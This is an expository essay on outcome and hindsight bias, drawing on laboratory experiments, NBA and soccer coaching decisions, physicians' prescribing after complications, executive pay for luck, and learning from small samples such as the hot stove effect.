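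The classic experiments on hindsight bias are in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 article. People read about an event, and some of them also read how it had ended. Those who read an ending judged it more likely than the others did, whether or not it was true. Reading an ending also changed which facts in the description they considered relevant. They couldn't put the ending out of their minds, and they overestimated how likely it would have seemed to people who hadn't read it.

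FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat these experiments and two failed ones. The successful one, from 2021, had 890 participants and an average effect size (*d*) of 0.60. Researchers have found hindsight bias in many other experiments, so the two failures probably cast more doubt on the original design than on the bias itself.

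Hindsight bias could explain part of the effect of outcomes on ratings. If a patient's death makes the risk of surgery seem larger, the decision to operate will seem more reckless. Baron and Hershey tried to prevent this by stating the odds, but in everyday cases people have to estimate them.

Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015), in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, studied how people judged a real decision, the choice of London to host the 2012 Games. About two weeks after the Games ended, they surveyed people in Britain and Germany and analysed 282 responses. People who thought the Games had gone better rated the decision higher, with correlations of 0.46 in Britain and 0.36 in Germany. People who thought a good outcome had been foreseeable also rated the decision higher, but this explained almost none of the link between the perceived outcome and the ratings.

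Nobody assigned these people to good or bad Games, though. Someone who liked the idea of a London Olympics from the start would presumably have praised both the decision and the Games, even without outcome bias.

In *Does Hindsight Bias Mediate Outcome Bias?*, Quinn, Pezzo and colleagues (2018) reached a similar conclusion from experiments that did vary the outcome. Their cases included a couple who put their life savings into a mutual fund and a social worker who decided not to report a child's broken arm as possible abuse. The outcome had a large direct effect on ratings of each decision. Hindsight bias, measured as the change in how likely people thought the outcome had been, explained little or none of this effect. Outcome bias in ratings of decision quality therefore seems to be more than hindsight bias.

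### Possible causes

Baron and Hershey suggested three causes of outcome bias. The first is that the result affects what a judge pays attention to. A death on the operating table may bring the risks to mind, and a success may bring the benefits to mind, even when the judge is trying to ignore the result.

Their second experiment tested this with 41 students, who rated surgical decisions and the importance of arguments for and against them, such as the argument that the operation might succeed, which would be better than ten more years in pain. When a physician had made the decision, the students gave more weight to the arguments that matched the outcome. When a patient had made it, they didn't, but the outcome still changed their ratings of the decision by 4.2 points, compared with 5.0 for physicians. In the gambles, the weights shifted with the result when someone had taken the gamble, but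 not clearly when someone had turned it down. Attention may therefore contribute to outcome bias, but it can't fully explain it.

People may also overextend a useful rule of thumb. Bad outcomes often come from bad decisions, so people may learn to judge decisions by their outcomes and keep doing so even when they have all the relevant facts. Some students who thought that outcomes should count gave this rule as their reason. Habit would also explain why people who reject the rule on reflection still seem to follow it, but Baron and Hershey didn't test this explanation directly.

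The third possible cause is that people see luck as a personal trait. One student wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions". Someone who believes this has a reason to let a lucky student choose the next deck of cards. But the evidence is again a few remarks, and many participants in the deck experiment said they couldn't judge the other student because everything was luck.

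Aiyer and colleagues found tentative evidence of another cause. People who had read about a success were more likely to think that most people would have made the same choice, and this accounted for about 15% of the outcome's effect. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis and treat it as exploratory.

### When an outcome is evidence

An outcome can be useful evidence when the odds are unknown. Suppose a judge doesn't know how dangerous an operation was and thinks death risks of 8% and 40% are equally likely. Of 1,000 such operations, 500 would have each level of risk, so 40 patients would die in the safer group and 200 in the riskier one. The riskier group accounts for 200 of the 240 deaths, or 83%. If the patient died, the judge should therefore raise the estimated probability that the risk was 40% from 50% to 83%. If the patient survived, the judge should lower it to 39%.

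If the judge already knows that the risk was 8%, they learn nothing about it from a death. They also learn little if the possible risks are close together. If the risk was either 8% or 10%, a death raises the probability that it was 10% only from 50% to 56%.

*Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, applies similar reasoning to trials. An accident is useful evidence to the extent that it was more likely under one side's version of the facts than under the other's. American judges have to weigh this usefulness against the danger that the accident will prejudice the jury.

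Outcomes can also reveal *actor information*, what the decision maker knew but the judge does not. Baron and Hershey discuss an earlier experiment in which nurses read about colleagues who had made mistakes, such as leaving a bed rail down. The nurses held a colleague more responsible if the patient then fell out of bed. This judgment may have been reasonable, because a fall makes it more likely that the patient was restless or not alert, which the nurse on duty could have noticed.

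In poker, the informative part of a result is often the opponent's cards. If a player calls a large bet and the opponent shows a very strong hand, an observer learns something about how that opponent plays and may suspect that the caller missed a warning sign.

Two philosophers go further and argue that an outcome can be evidence even when the judge knows everything the decision maker knew. Hedden, in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, points out that people are often unsure what their evidence supports. In one example, an analyst studies data on a chemical and a rare cancer but can't remember how to write one step of the formula. One version gives an exposed person a 99.9% chance of getting the cancer, the other gives 0.1%, and the analyst thinks each is equally likely to be right. If an exposed person then gets the cancer, the analyst should be almost certain that the first version was right,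 and therefore that the original data strongly supported predicting the cancer.

In *Rationality in Hindsight*, Bronfman makes a similar argument with a fictional basketball star who is choosing between Cleveland and Miami. A fan studies the reports, thinks they favour Cleveland and is surprised when the player chooses Miami. According to Bronfman, the fan now has some evidence of having misread the reports. As with the operation, this is because the player was less likely to choose Miami if the reports favoured Cleveland than if they didn't.

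Bronfman leaves open how much the fan should change their mind. Suppose the fan was 80% sure that the reports supported a 60% chance that the player would choose Cleveland, and 20% sure that they supported a 40% chance. After the player chooses Miami, the fan's confidence in the first reading should fall only slightly, from 80% to about 73%.

The argument doesn't apply to someone who is rightly certain of what the evidence supported. Bronfman says that criticism based on information people couldn't have had can be correct and still be unfair in its tone. He compares the critic to a diner who dislikes cherries and scolds a friend for eating cherry cake without mentioning that dislike. Like the diner, a critic who knows the outcome hasn't faced the same test, and should admit that they might have made the same prediction.

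Hedden and Bronfman seem right that outcomes should slightly change our opinion of many real decisions. But this doesn't justify the ratings in Baron and Hershey's gambles. People can disagree about whether an 80% chance of $300 is better than a certain $200, but both sides expect the gamble to lose one time in five, so a loss can't show which side is right. In the deck experiment, the first card did carry information, but anyone who used it correctly would have preferred the student who lost.

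The medical cases are less clear, because people may not fully believe the stated risk. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the true risk was 40% instead of 8%. A death should raise that chance to 36%, and the reader's average estimate of the risk from 11% to 19%. Baron and Hershey accept that some people may have doubted the figures, but regard their judgments as biased unless they had a good reason for doubt. Doubt is also unlikely to explain the results for the gambles, where the odds were clearest and the effect on the ratings was larger than in the medical cases.

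Hershey and Baron themselves complained in 1992 that research on judging by outcomes often failed to establish a bias. In *Judgment by Outcomes*, Lipshitz (1995) replied that researchers can study how people use outcomes without first settling whether doing so is a bias. But few of these experiments can establish how far a particular outcome should change a judgment, which is the important question in practice. Hedden also accepts that people can change their minds more than the evidence justifies, or do so to protect their self-esteem.

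### Blame and moral luck

Outcomes also affect how much people blame someone. *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, by Kneer and Skoczeń, gives the example of Frank and Su, who both drive to work well rested and within the speed limit. A child jumps in front of Frank's car and dies, while Su arrives without incident. People tend to blame Frank more, although neither driver controlled whether a child would appear. Philosophers call this *moral luck*, and it is a puzzle for anyone who believes that people are responsible only for what they can control.

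The puzzle of moral luck may be smaller than philosophers have assumed. *No luck for moral luck* (Kneer and Machery, 2018) found that the vast majority of people judge two drivers who differ only in luck alike when they compare them side by side. When each person sees only one case, outcomes do affect judgments of wrongness, permissibility, blame and punishment. Kneer and Machery trace this effect to differences in how likely people think the harm was, and therefore how negligent they think the driver was.

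Kneer and Skoczeń tested this explanation by giving 169 people a story about Ms Russel, a strawberry farmer who houses her workers near a river that flooded two years ago. She spends the year's budget on their kitchens instead of flood protection. In one version the river stays low, and in the other a downpour "that nobody saw coming" floods the houses and kills a worker and two children.

People who had read about the flood thought that Ms Russel had less reason to expect a dry year, and judged her more negligent and more blameworthy. Once the researchers accounted for people's judgments of her negligence and of her reason to expect a dry year, the flood had no clear effect on blame. Hindsight bias may therefore matter more for blame than for ratings of decision quality. But the statistics can't rule out that some people blamed her first and then exaggerated the risk to justify the blame.

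Kneer and Skoczeń consider the change in perceived risk a bias, partly because it is much smaller when the same person judges both versions. That evidence isn't conclusive. Someone who sees both versions can tell that the facts beforehand were the same, while someone who sees only the version with a flood has some reason to suspect that the warning signs were stronger.

In their later experiments, the most effective remedy was to have an expert state how likely the harm had been beforehand. Having people estimate the risk before they learned the outcome, or imagine other outcomes, helped somewhat. This result doesn't settle the dispute, because the expert's figure would correct a biased estimate but would also remove the uncertainty that makes an outcome informative.

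However, perceived risk and negligence explained only about a third of the flood's effect on how much punishment people thought Ms Russel deserved. Kneer and Skoczeń don't regard the effect on punishment as a bias. People seem to treat the harm itself as a reason to punish, separately from how badly she decided.

### Rewarding results to influence behaviour

Rewarding or punishing results can be useful even when the results reveal nothing about a particular decision, because people change their behaviour in response. Suppose that a project succeeds 70% of the time if its manager is careful and 50% of the time if not, and that nobody else can see whether the manager was careful. Being careful costs the manager effort that they value at $10,000. A fixed salary gives them no financial reason to make that effort. With a bonus for success, being careful raises their average pay by 20% of the bonus,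 so any bonus above $50,000 is enough if average pay is all that matters to them.

If the bonus is $60,000, the company can expect the manager to be careful, so a failure is probably bad luck. The company must still withhold the bonus after a failure, or the bonus would have no effect, so three careful managers in ten will miss out through no fault of their own. The scheme can also discourage good risks. A manager who is paid only for success may turn down a project with a 40% chance of a very large profit for one that will almost certainly make a small profit.

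Baron and Hershey mention related reasons for holding people responsible for their results. Decision makers may lie about what they knew, and a judge may have little other evidence. A general rule that punishes worse consequences more severely may also set a clearer precedent than a separate inquiry into what each person knew. These are reasons for choosing a system of rewards and penalties, but they don't justify a lower rating for the quality of someone's thinking, which is what Baron and Hershey asked their students to judge.

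## Outcome bias in sport, medicine and pay

The students in Baron and Hershey's experiments judged strangers' decisions and mostly had nothing at stake. Coaches, club boards and doctors know far more about the decisions they judge, and a mistake can lose them games or money, or harm a patient. To test whether outcomes bias their judgement too, researchers look for cases in which only chance separates a good result from a bad one, then compare what people do next. In poker, the last card can make that difference. In sport, the difference between winning and losing by one point, or between scoring and hitting the goalpost, is close to pure chance.

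### One-point wins and one-point losses

A basketball team that wins by one point has played about as well as one that loses by one, so a coach should draw nearly the same conclusion about strategy from either result. In *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015) model this with a coach who is unsure which of two game plans suits the team.

Suppose the right plan wins by an average of three points and the wrong one loses by three. Individual results vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 13.3 points, the usual gap between bookmakers' forecasts and final margins in American professional football. Both coaches in the table start out 60% sure that the current plan is right. The first updates that belief with Bayes' theorem, using only the margin. The second does the same, then doubles the odds after any win and halves them after any loss, although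 the margin already shows whether the team won.

| Result | Confidence in the plan, using the margin only | Confidence with extra weight on winning or losing |
|---|---|---|
| Win by 20 | 75% | 86% |
| Win by 1 | 61% | 76% |
| Loss by 1 | 59% | 42% |
| Loss by 20 | 43% | 28% |

A coach with outcome bias and a coach without it both change plans after losing by 20, but only the biased coach does so after losing by one, so the bias is easiest to see in close games.

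Lefgren and colleagues looked for outcome bias in more than 20,000 games in the NBA, the top American basketball league. Price summarises the results in Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*. Coaches were 17% more likely to change which five players started the next game after a close loss than after a close win. The likelihood of a change dropped abruptly between a one-point loss and a one-point win. Yet teams that narrowly lost had nearly the same record as teams that narrowly won, both over the previous five games and over the next five.

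Free throws, which a player takes unopposed after a foul, provided a second test. A team takes about 25 a game and makes 75% of them, so chance alone gives its total a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. In one game in 2010, the Detroit Pistons made 10 of 22 while their opponents made 22 of 24. If both teams had shot at the usual rate, the Pistons would have gained about ten points relative to their opponents, enough to turn their six-point loss into a win. When opponents made 80% of their free throws instead of 70%, coaches were about half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up for the next game.

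A team whose opponents shot free throws badly in one game didn't consistently have the same luck in others, and bookmakers' forecasts hardly anticipated which team would be luckier. This suggests that the opponents' percentage doesn't much reflect coaching, such as telling players to foul the worst shooters.

An earlier version of the paper, Lefgren, Platt and Price (2011), studied American football, where coaches choose between passing and running, using data on 5,661 games over 25 seasons. After games decided by six points or less, losing teams that had passed ten percentage points more than average passed 1.45 percentage points more than average the following week. For winning teams that had done the same, the figure was 2.5, so winners stuck more closely to what they had been doing. Only the part of the margin that bookmakers had not forecast gave coaches new information, but they reacted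 just as strongly to the part that had been forecast.

The football evidence is weaker than the basketball evidence. Narrow winners were 1.8 percentage points more likely than narrow losers to win their next game (margin of error about −1.6 to 5.2), so a narrow win may have carried some information. This seems less of a problem in the second half of the season, when a narrow win did not improve on predictions from the team's earlier record but coaches still reacted to it. Also, teams that are behind late in a game tend to pass more to save time. A loser's share of passes may therefore be a poorer guide to the coach's plan, and would vary more from week to week even if the coach were unbiased. Basketball coaches choose their starters before the game, which avoids this problem.

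Meier, Flepp and Franck (2023), in *Replication*, confirmed the basketball result and found similar patterns in women's and college basketball and in American football, although the bias had weakened over time. *Does Losing Lead to Winning?* re-examined another well-known basketball finding, that being slightly behind makes a team more likely to win, and found support for it only in NBA games from the years of the original study.

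The difference in behaviour between narrow winners and narrow losers doesn't show which group is making the mistake. In the model, both are, because the winners are too complacent and the losers too worried. According to BYU News, published by the researchers' university, Lefgren and colleagues estimated that hasty changes led to about one extra loss per team each season. That estimate depends on their model and is less certain than the difference in behaviour. The two groups' similar records afterwards can't confirm or refute it, since both may be losing games they could have won.

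Players can also lose their jobs over narrow losses. *When and Why Do Supervisors' Evaluations Overweight Subordinates' Performance Outcomes?* (Ferguson, 2025) compared coaches' ratings of professional football players after narrow wins and narrow losses. Coaches lowered their ratings sharply after the losses, and player turnover tripled. The bias was stronger when objective measures of performance were less complete and coaches had to rely more on their own judgement.

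### Shots that hit the post

A team that loses by a point has played slightly worse, at least on the scoreboard, than one that wins by a point. In *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, Gauriot and Page (2019) studied soccer shots that hit the frame of the goal, where the result is closer to pure chance. A tiny difference in where the ball strikes the post can decide whether it bounces in or out. They report in The Conversation that they collected more than 13,000 such shots. They compared the shots that went in with shots from similar places that stayed out.

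Players who scored got significantly more playing time in the next match and were more likely to start it. Journalists and fans also rated them higher. The researchers checked whether the scorers were simply better players and found no significant difference in average performance between the two groups (University of Technology Sydney, 2019).

Some of the reward may be reasonable, because a goal helps the team however it goes in, and a journalist rating a player's contribution can fairly count it. The extra playing time is harder to defend, because it should depend on how well the player is likely to do next. A coach could reply that scoring builds confidence, or that fans want to see the scorer again, but neither would mean the player had shown more skill.

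The lucky goal helped most when it was critical to the result or when the player wasn't yet established in the team. The larger effect for new players would make sense if coaches mistook the lucky bounce for evidence of ability, since they had less other evidence about those players.

American Soccer Analysis' *Coaches Reward Goalscorers. But Should They?* gives an idea of the size of such rewards, using good scoring chances of every kind. Players who scored from one played an average of 67 minutes afterwards, about 10% more than those who missed. Scoring from a good chance, unlike a lucky bounce, may show skill, but older players got a similar reward even though their coaches should already have known how well they could shoot.

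### Dismissing the coach

Club boards judge the coaches in turn. *Outcome Bias Under Pressure* (Jedelhauser, Flepp and colleagues, 2024) meas ​ures luck by counting injuries to opponents' key players, meaning those who started more than 90% of the games they were fit for. These injuries make matches easier to win, but a coach can't cause them. The measure is the number of injuries a team has benefited from so far in a season, minus the median for its league. The data cover five seasons in the top English, Spanish, Italian, French and German leagues and include 149 coach dismissals.

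On average, about 1% of coaches lost their jobs after a match. One standard deviation more luck, or about 1.6 extra injuries among opponents, reduced that risk by 28%. The effect came almost entirely from bad luck, and good luck gave coaches no clear protection. The researchers reported that one standard deviation more bad luck raised the risk by 52%, but their coefficient implies about 36%. Bad luck mattered more when the team was further below its previous season's finishing position.

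The figure of 28% is hard to interpret because it compares teams with the same share of wins, and injuries to opponents should help a coach mainly by producing better results. Of two coaches with the same record, a careful board should think less of the one who faced weaker opponents, and a board that looks only at the record should treat them alike. The share of wins counts draws as losses and ignores margins, which may explain some of the remaining effect. With no adjustments, the reduction is about 22%, which seems a safer estimate.

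Van Ours (2025), in *For What It's Worth*, used *expected goals* to study 264 changes of manager in the same five leagues between 2017 and 2025. Expected goals are the number of goals an average player would score from the chances a team creates. Because goals are rare, this number is often a better guide to future results than the actual score. In all five leagues, poor results in the last three matches made a change of manager more likely. Poor performance in those matches, measured by expected goals, had a clear effect only in Germany.

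Results could still contain information that expected goals miss. The measure ignores who takes the shots, so a team with poor strikers will keep scoring less than expected. But betting prices suggest that people make too much of differences between results and expected goals. Using prices from a betting exchange, *When the league table lies* (Flepp, Merz and Franck, 2024) found that bettors risking their own money overestimated teams whose results had been better than their expected goals and underestimated teams whose results had been worse.

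In van Ours's data, clubs that replaced a manager after a disappointing run won 0.24 to 0.42 more points per match afterwards, depending on the league. Van Ours attributes this to regression to the mean, since clubs tend to change managers when their luck has been unusually bad. By the end of the season, these clubs were about as far behind the bookmakers' expectations as when they made the change, though this comparison isn't decisive because bookmakers can adjust their expectations to a new manager. More persuasively, an earlier study by Flepp and Franck found that results recovered after a run of bad luck whether or not the club had replaced its manager.

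A board may also know that its coach was unlucky and dismiss the coach anyway. Van Ours suggests that clubs answer to people who don't judge performance by expected goals. If fans and sponsors demand a change, dismissing the coach could serve the board's interests even if it doesn't help the team.

### The next patient

In The Conversation, the health economist Manasvini Singh describes a study of more than 86,000 births over 21 years at two academic hospitals. After complications with one method of delivery, physicians were more likely to use the other for their next patient. For example, after a complicated caesarean they were 3.4% more likely to switch to a vaginal delivery. If 70 in 100 such patients would otherwise have had a vaginal delivery, that means about two more per 100.

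The effect is small, probably because most patients clearly need one method or the other. Singh told Quartz that each physician has a personal threshold for performing a caesarean, and that a complicated vaginal delivery may lower it slightly. Only patients near the threshold would then get a different method.

The last patient's complication may be informative, since it could be a sign that the physician is less skilled at one method or that the ward is short of staff that day. But the 231 physicians in the study averaged about 370 births each in these records alone, so a single case should rarely change their opinion of a method. Singh also says in Medical Brief that there is no evidence that switching prevents further complications. The study is still less conclusive than the one on goalposts, because complications are less random than the bounce of a ball off a post.

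Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues (2006) found a larger reaction to bad outcomes with warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots but makes serious bleeding more likely. Doctors give it to people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, to reduce their risk of a stroke. The researchers used records from Ontario to compare similar patients whom the same physician treated before and after another of the physician's patients had bled while taking warfarin. Differences between the patients of cautious and bold physicians therefore can't explain the result.

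After the bleed, the odds that a patient received warfarin were 21% lower. If half of such patients had received it before, about 44% would receive it afterwards. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from a 38% reduction in the odds to no reduction.

A physician should learn very little about warfarin's general risks from one patient's bleed. Suppose the physician's knowledge is equivalent to having seen 1,000 patients, 20 of whom bled. One more patient who bleeds raises the estimated risk only from 2.0% to 2.1%. The bleed might be better evidence about the physician's own practice, since patients on warfarin need regular blood tests and the physician may not be supervising them closely enough.

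A physician who learned evenly from experience would prescribe more warfarin after an untreated patient had a stroke. But Choudhry and colleagues conclude that strokes possibly linked to too little warfarin may not affect later prescribing. Physicians may feel more responsible for harm from a drug they prescribed than for harm they failed to prevent. If so, this is more than outcome bias, because their reaction depends on who seemed to have caused the bad outcome as well as on how bad it was.

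### Pay for luck

Companies sometimes reward their chief executives for events that the executives didn't influence. Lefgren and colleagues report that the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan showed, in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?* (2001), that executives' pay responds to share-price movements caused by factors outside their control. An oil company, for example, usually becomes more valuable when the world price of oil rises, whoever runs it.

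A bonus for good results can make sense when nobody can see how hard a manager works, even though it sometimes rewards luck. But a board can see some kinds of luck, such as a rise in the price of oil, and can try to leave their effect out of the bonus. If a company's shares rise by 30% in a year when those of similar companies rise by 28%, the board could pay a bonus only for the extra two percentage points. The manager would have nearly the same reason to work hard and would carry less risk. Under what economists call the *informativeness principle*, pay should depend on a measure only if it adds information about what the person did. Gauriot and Page argue that rewards for lucky goals break this principle.

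But boards can reward luck without misjudging an executive's decisions. Many executives receive shares, which rise and fall with the whole market, and removing that effect takes a more complicated contract. When an industry is booming, rival firms may also offer executives more, so a board may have to raise pay to keep them. The subtitle of Bertrand and Mullainathan's paper, *The Ones Without Principals Are*, suggests weak supervision as another explanation. In economics, a principal is someone on whose behalf another person acts, and a company's principals are its owners. Executives without a strong owner to supervise them may be able to take credit for good luck because the board is too weak to stop them, even if its members judge the executives' decisions well.

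### Compared with the laboratory

The sports and medical studies show that outcomes influence experienced people who have strong reasons to judge well. They also show effects on actions, such as changing a line-up or a treatment, while Baron and Hershey mostly measured ratings. These coaches and doctors are reacting to the results of their own choices, which they understand better than any outside judge could.

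The main disadvantage is that researchers can see what these people did but not what they believed. A coach may change the line-up to shake up the players, and a doctor may avoid a drug after a bleed for fear of a second complaint, even if neither thinks the original decision was wrong. In the laboratory, researchers can ask people directly about the quality of a decision and show them exactly what part luck played. Jedelhauser and colleagues cite an experiment by Brownback and Kuhn (2019) in which people could see exactly how much effort someone had made and how lucky that person had been, and still punished bad luck.

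Researchers outside the laboratory have to rely on cases where chance happened to decide the result. Shots that hit the post are the clearest example, and basketball games decided by one point are nearly as good. Medical complications are much less clear, because whatever harmed one patient may be a real risk to the next. Even the best of these comparisons apply only to close results. A coach who loses by 20 points has good reason to reconsider the strategy, and comparing one-point games can't show whether the coach then changes it too much or too little.

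## Experiments on learning from a few results

When a coach changes the line-up after a narrow loss, nobody knows how good the old line-up was. In an experiment, researchers set the odds and record every result a learner sees, so they can tell when the learner has given up a good option because of bad luck.

### The law of small numbers

Tversky and Kahneman (1971), in *Belief in the law of small numbers*, asked 84 psychologists at two professional meetings to imagine that an experiment on 20 people had given a statistically significant result, 2.23 standard errors from zero. The psychologists then estimated how likely another 10 people, tested separately, were to give a significant result in a one-sided test. Their median answer was 85%. A reasonable answer is about 48%, and only 9 of the 84 gave an answer close to that.

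Suppose the true effect is equal to the observed effect. With half as many people, the expected result is 2.23 × √½, or about 1.58 standard errors from zero. The test requires 1.64, so the second group will fall short of significance slightly more than half the time.

The law of large numbers guarantees that the average of a very large sample will be close to the true average. Tversky and Kahneman used the phrase "law of small numbers" for the mistaken belief that small samples are as reliable as large ones. In one of their examples, the average IQ in a city is 100 and a researcher tests 50 children chosen at random. The first child scores 150. The expected average for the whole sample is then 101, because the other 49 children should average 100. Many people still answer 100 because they expect low scores to cancel the high one, but the other scores only dilute it. Gamblers make the same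 mistake when they bet on tails because a coin has just come up heads several times.

Another question was about a student who had found a surprising effect in 40 animals and a weaker, non-significant one in 20 more. The difference between the two results was only about half its standard error, so it needed no explanation. Yet the most popular advice, chosen by 30 of 77 respondents, was to look for one. A poker player who wins 8 bb/100 over 10,000 hands and loses 2 bb/100 over the next 10,000 is in much the same position. With a standard deviation of 80 bb per 100 hands, the standard error of this 10 bb/100 difference is about 11 bb/100, but the player can easily find a reason for it, such as tougher opponents or a bad new habit. Tversky and Kahneman thought experience doesn't cure the belief because people who always find a cause never notice how much results vary by chance.

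These questions were hypothetical. In *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017) paid people for their answers about coin flips, and they still overestimated how often short sequences would be balanced between heads and tails. The same people underestimated how reliable large samples are. Someone with both biases would trust a week of poker results too much and a year of them too little.

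### Choosing after a few draws

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) studied how people choose when they have to discover the odds themselves. They gave 100 students in Israel choices such as 3 points for certain or a 10% chance of 32 points, with each point worth 2 cents. Half the students read the amounts and probabilities. The others saw two unlabelled buttons, one for each option, and clicking a button showed one result drawn at random from its option. They could click as often as they liked for free before choosing one button to play for money.

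The table gives the share of students who chose the option with the higher expected value in four of the six problems.

| Better option | Other option | Students who read the odds | Students who sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |
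| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |

The students who sampled chose as if rare results hardly mattered. They went by the usual result, so they took the 80% chance of 4 points and turned down the 10% chance of 32. Most of them also preferred a small chance of a large loss to a small certain loss, like someone who goes without insurance because nothing has gone wrong so far.

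The main reason was that they stopped early. The median student drew 15 times per problem, or about seven times from each button. Someone who draws seven times from the option with a 10% chance of 32 points has a 48% chance of never seeing the prize. In the experiment, 18 of 25 students never saw it, probably in part because many drew fewer than seven times. Across all six problems, 78% of students saw the rare result less often than expected from its probability.

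Small samples have this effect even though they are right on average. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from an option with a 10% chance of a prize, they can expect an average of two prizes each. About 392 people will see fewer than two and 323 will see more. The second group's extra prizes offset the first group's shortfall, but more people will underestimate the chance than overestimate it.

The students also seemed to give more weight to their later draws. Hertwig and colleagues split each student's draws into an earlier and a later half and used the average payoff in each half to predict the final choice. The average from the later half predicted 75% of choices correctly, and the average from the earlier half predicted 59%.

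Researchers disagree about how much of the pattern is psychological. Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that sampling error could explain it, since people can't give proper weight to something they haven't seen (cited in Barron and Ursino, 2013, *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*). If so, the students used their evidence sensibly and just needed more of it. If people also underweight rare results they have seen, more draws would only partly help. The difference between the earlier and later draws suggests that sampling error doesn't explain the whole pattern, though it seems to explain a large part of it.

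A short record will make some kinds of strategy look better than they are and others look worse. Mauboussin's stock, which rises 1% three times in four and otherwise falls 10%, has a 42% chance of showing only gains over its first three periods. A good tournament player's short record, by contrast, will probably include none of the large prizes.

### The hot stove effect

In these experiments, the students could sample both options freely. In most of life, people learn about an option only by choosing it, so they stop learning about it when they give it up.

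Suppose an option pays +3 or −1 with equal chance, for an expected value of +1. A learner keeps choosing it until the average payoff is negative, then switches permanently to an alternative that pays nothing. Half the learners get −1 on the first try and never return, so they go on believing that the option loses 1 each time. Another 4% or so win at first but quit after later losses, so about 54% eventually abandon the better option.

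If the option instead pays +1 or −3, its expected value is −1. Half of the learners are lucky on the first try and keep choosing it, but only about 2% still choose it after ten tries, and eventually everyone gives it up. Good luck with a bad option therefore misleads people only for a while, because they keep trying it, but bad luck can make them give up a good option permanently.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on a hot one again, or on a cold one either. They argued that the effect makes people and organisations avoid risky and unfamiliar options even if they don't dislike risk or change. Slower or less precise learning reduces the problem, but it also makes people persist longer with options that really are bad.

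In the example above, if learners try the option at least three times before judging it, the share who eventually abandon the good option falls from 54% to 25%, but the average loss on the bad option rises from about 2.4 to 3.6. Whether the extra trials are worthwhile depends on how common good options are and how long the learner can use one. For someone who can choose the good option another 1,000 times, the extra loss of 1.2 is small compared with the possible gain.

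Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that the effect occurs even when people only try an option less often after a poor start, rather than giving it up completely. Suppose players who exactly break even try a new form of poker for 200 hands, then play 1,000 more if they are ahead but only 100 more if they are behind. With a standard deviation of 80 bb/100, Denrell's formula gives an average recorded win rate of −11 bb/100, and about 59% of the players will have a losing record. The average is negative because 1,000 new hands dilute a good start, while a bad start still makes up two-thirds of a player's record. The same mechanism pulled down the plain averages in the online poker data.

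Learners who use Bayes' theorem give less weight to short records, so their beliefs are correct on average. Even so, Denrell proved that most of these learners end up too pessimistic about a typical option if payoffs and prior beliefs follow bell curves. The average stays correct because a minority is more optimistic.

The logic of the hot stove effect is clear, but its importance in real people's choices has been harder to show. Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect and the tendency*, had 42 students in Japan choose 400 times between two buttons, one giving 3 points for certain and the other an 80% chance of 4. They saw only the result of the button they pressed. Neglect of rare results should make people favour the risky button, which fails only one time in five, while the hot stove effect should make them avoid it. The students chose the risky button 48%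 of the time, compared with 63% in an earlier study of the same problem.

Fujikawa took this as evidence that the hot stove effect is about as important as reliance on small samples. But the comparison is between different students in different countries, and the 15-percentage-point gap is only about twice its standard error, assuming both groups varied equally. More strikingly, three students pressed the risky button exactly once in 400 rounds, as someone might after an unlucky first try. Two others never pressed it, which the hot stove effect can't explain.

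*The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) reports a more direct comparison. In a game, 101 people decided whether to collect honey from hives of different varieties of bee. Friendly bees earned them 2 cents and dangerous ones cost them 10. One group learned what a hive contained only if they tried it, while the other also learned about the hives they avoided. In a later test without feedback, the first group chose correctly 71.5% of the time and the second 81.5%. The first group also thought that 36% of hives were dangerous and the second 28%, when the true figure was 25%, though this second difference could more easily be due to chance.

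There was no luck in this game, because each variety was always friendly or always dangerous. People avoided too many hives because they noticed only one of the two features that together marked a dangerous bee. The experiment supports the general point that avoiding an option preserves mistakes about it, but doesn't show how strongly people react to bad luck. Rich and Gureckis note that the simple hot stove effect has been surprisingly difficult to produce in the laboratory. This may be because people realize that avoiding an option stops them from learning about it. Those who got no information about avoided hives tried more hives at the start, presumably to learn about them.

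Similarly, a poker player who gives up a profitable bluff after it fails once will get no further results from it that could correct the mistake.

### Checking results more often

More frequent feedback should help people learn, but it can also make them avoid favourable risks. Samuelson's colleague turned down an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, but offered to take 100 such bets. Suppose each dollar lost feels as bad as $2.50 gained feels good. If the colleague looks at the result of every toss, a single bet is worth ½ × 200 − ½ × 250 = −25, so refusing is better. If the colleague looks only at the total after two tosses, the two bets together are worth ¼ × 400 + ½ × 100 − ¼ × 500 = +25. The value rises because one win and one loss now count as a single gain of $100 instead of a gain of $200 and a painful loss of $100.

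Economists call this combination of sensitivity to losses and frequent checking *myopic loss aversion*. Thaler and colleagues tested it in *The Effect of Myopia and Loss Aversion on Risk Taking* (1997), an experiment in which people learned about investments from experience. Those who got the most frequent feedback took the least risk and earned the least money, although they had the most information. People also took more risk when the researchers raised all the payoffs enough to eliminate losses, which suggests they had been reacting to the losses themselves.

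It is less clear how far this applies outside the laboratory. Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger (2024), in *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking*, note that many studies have supported the effect but recent evidence suggests it may be limited to highly artificial settings.

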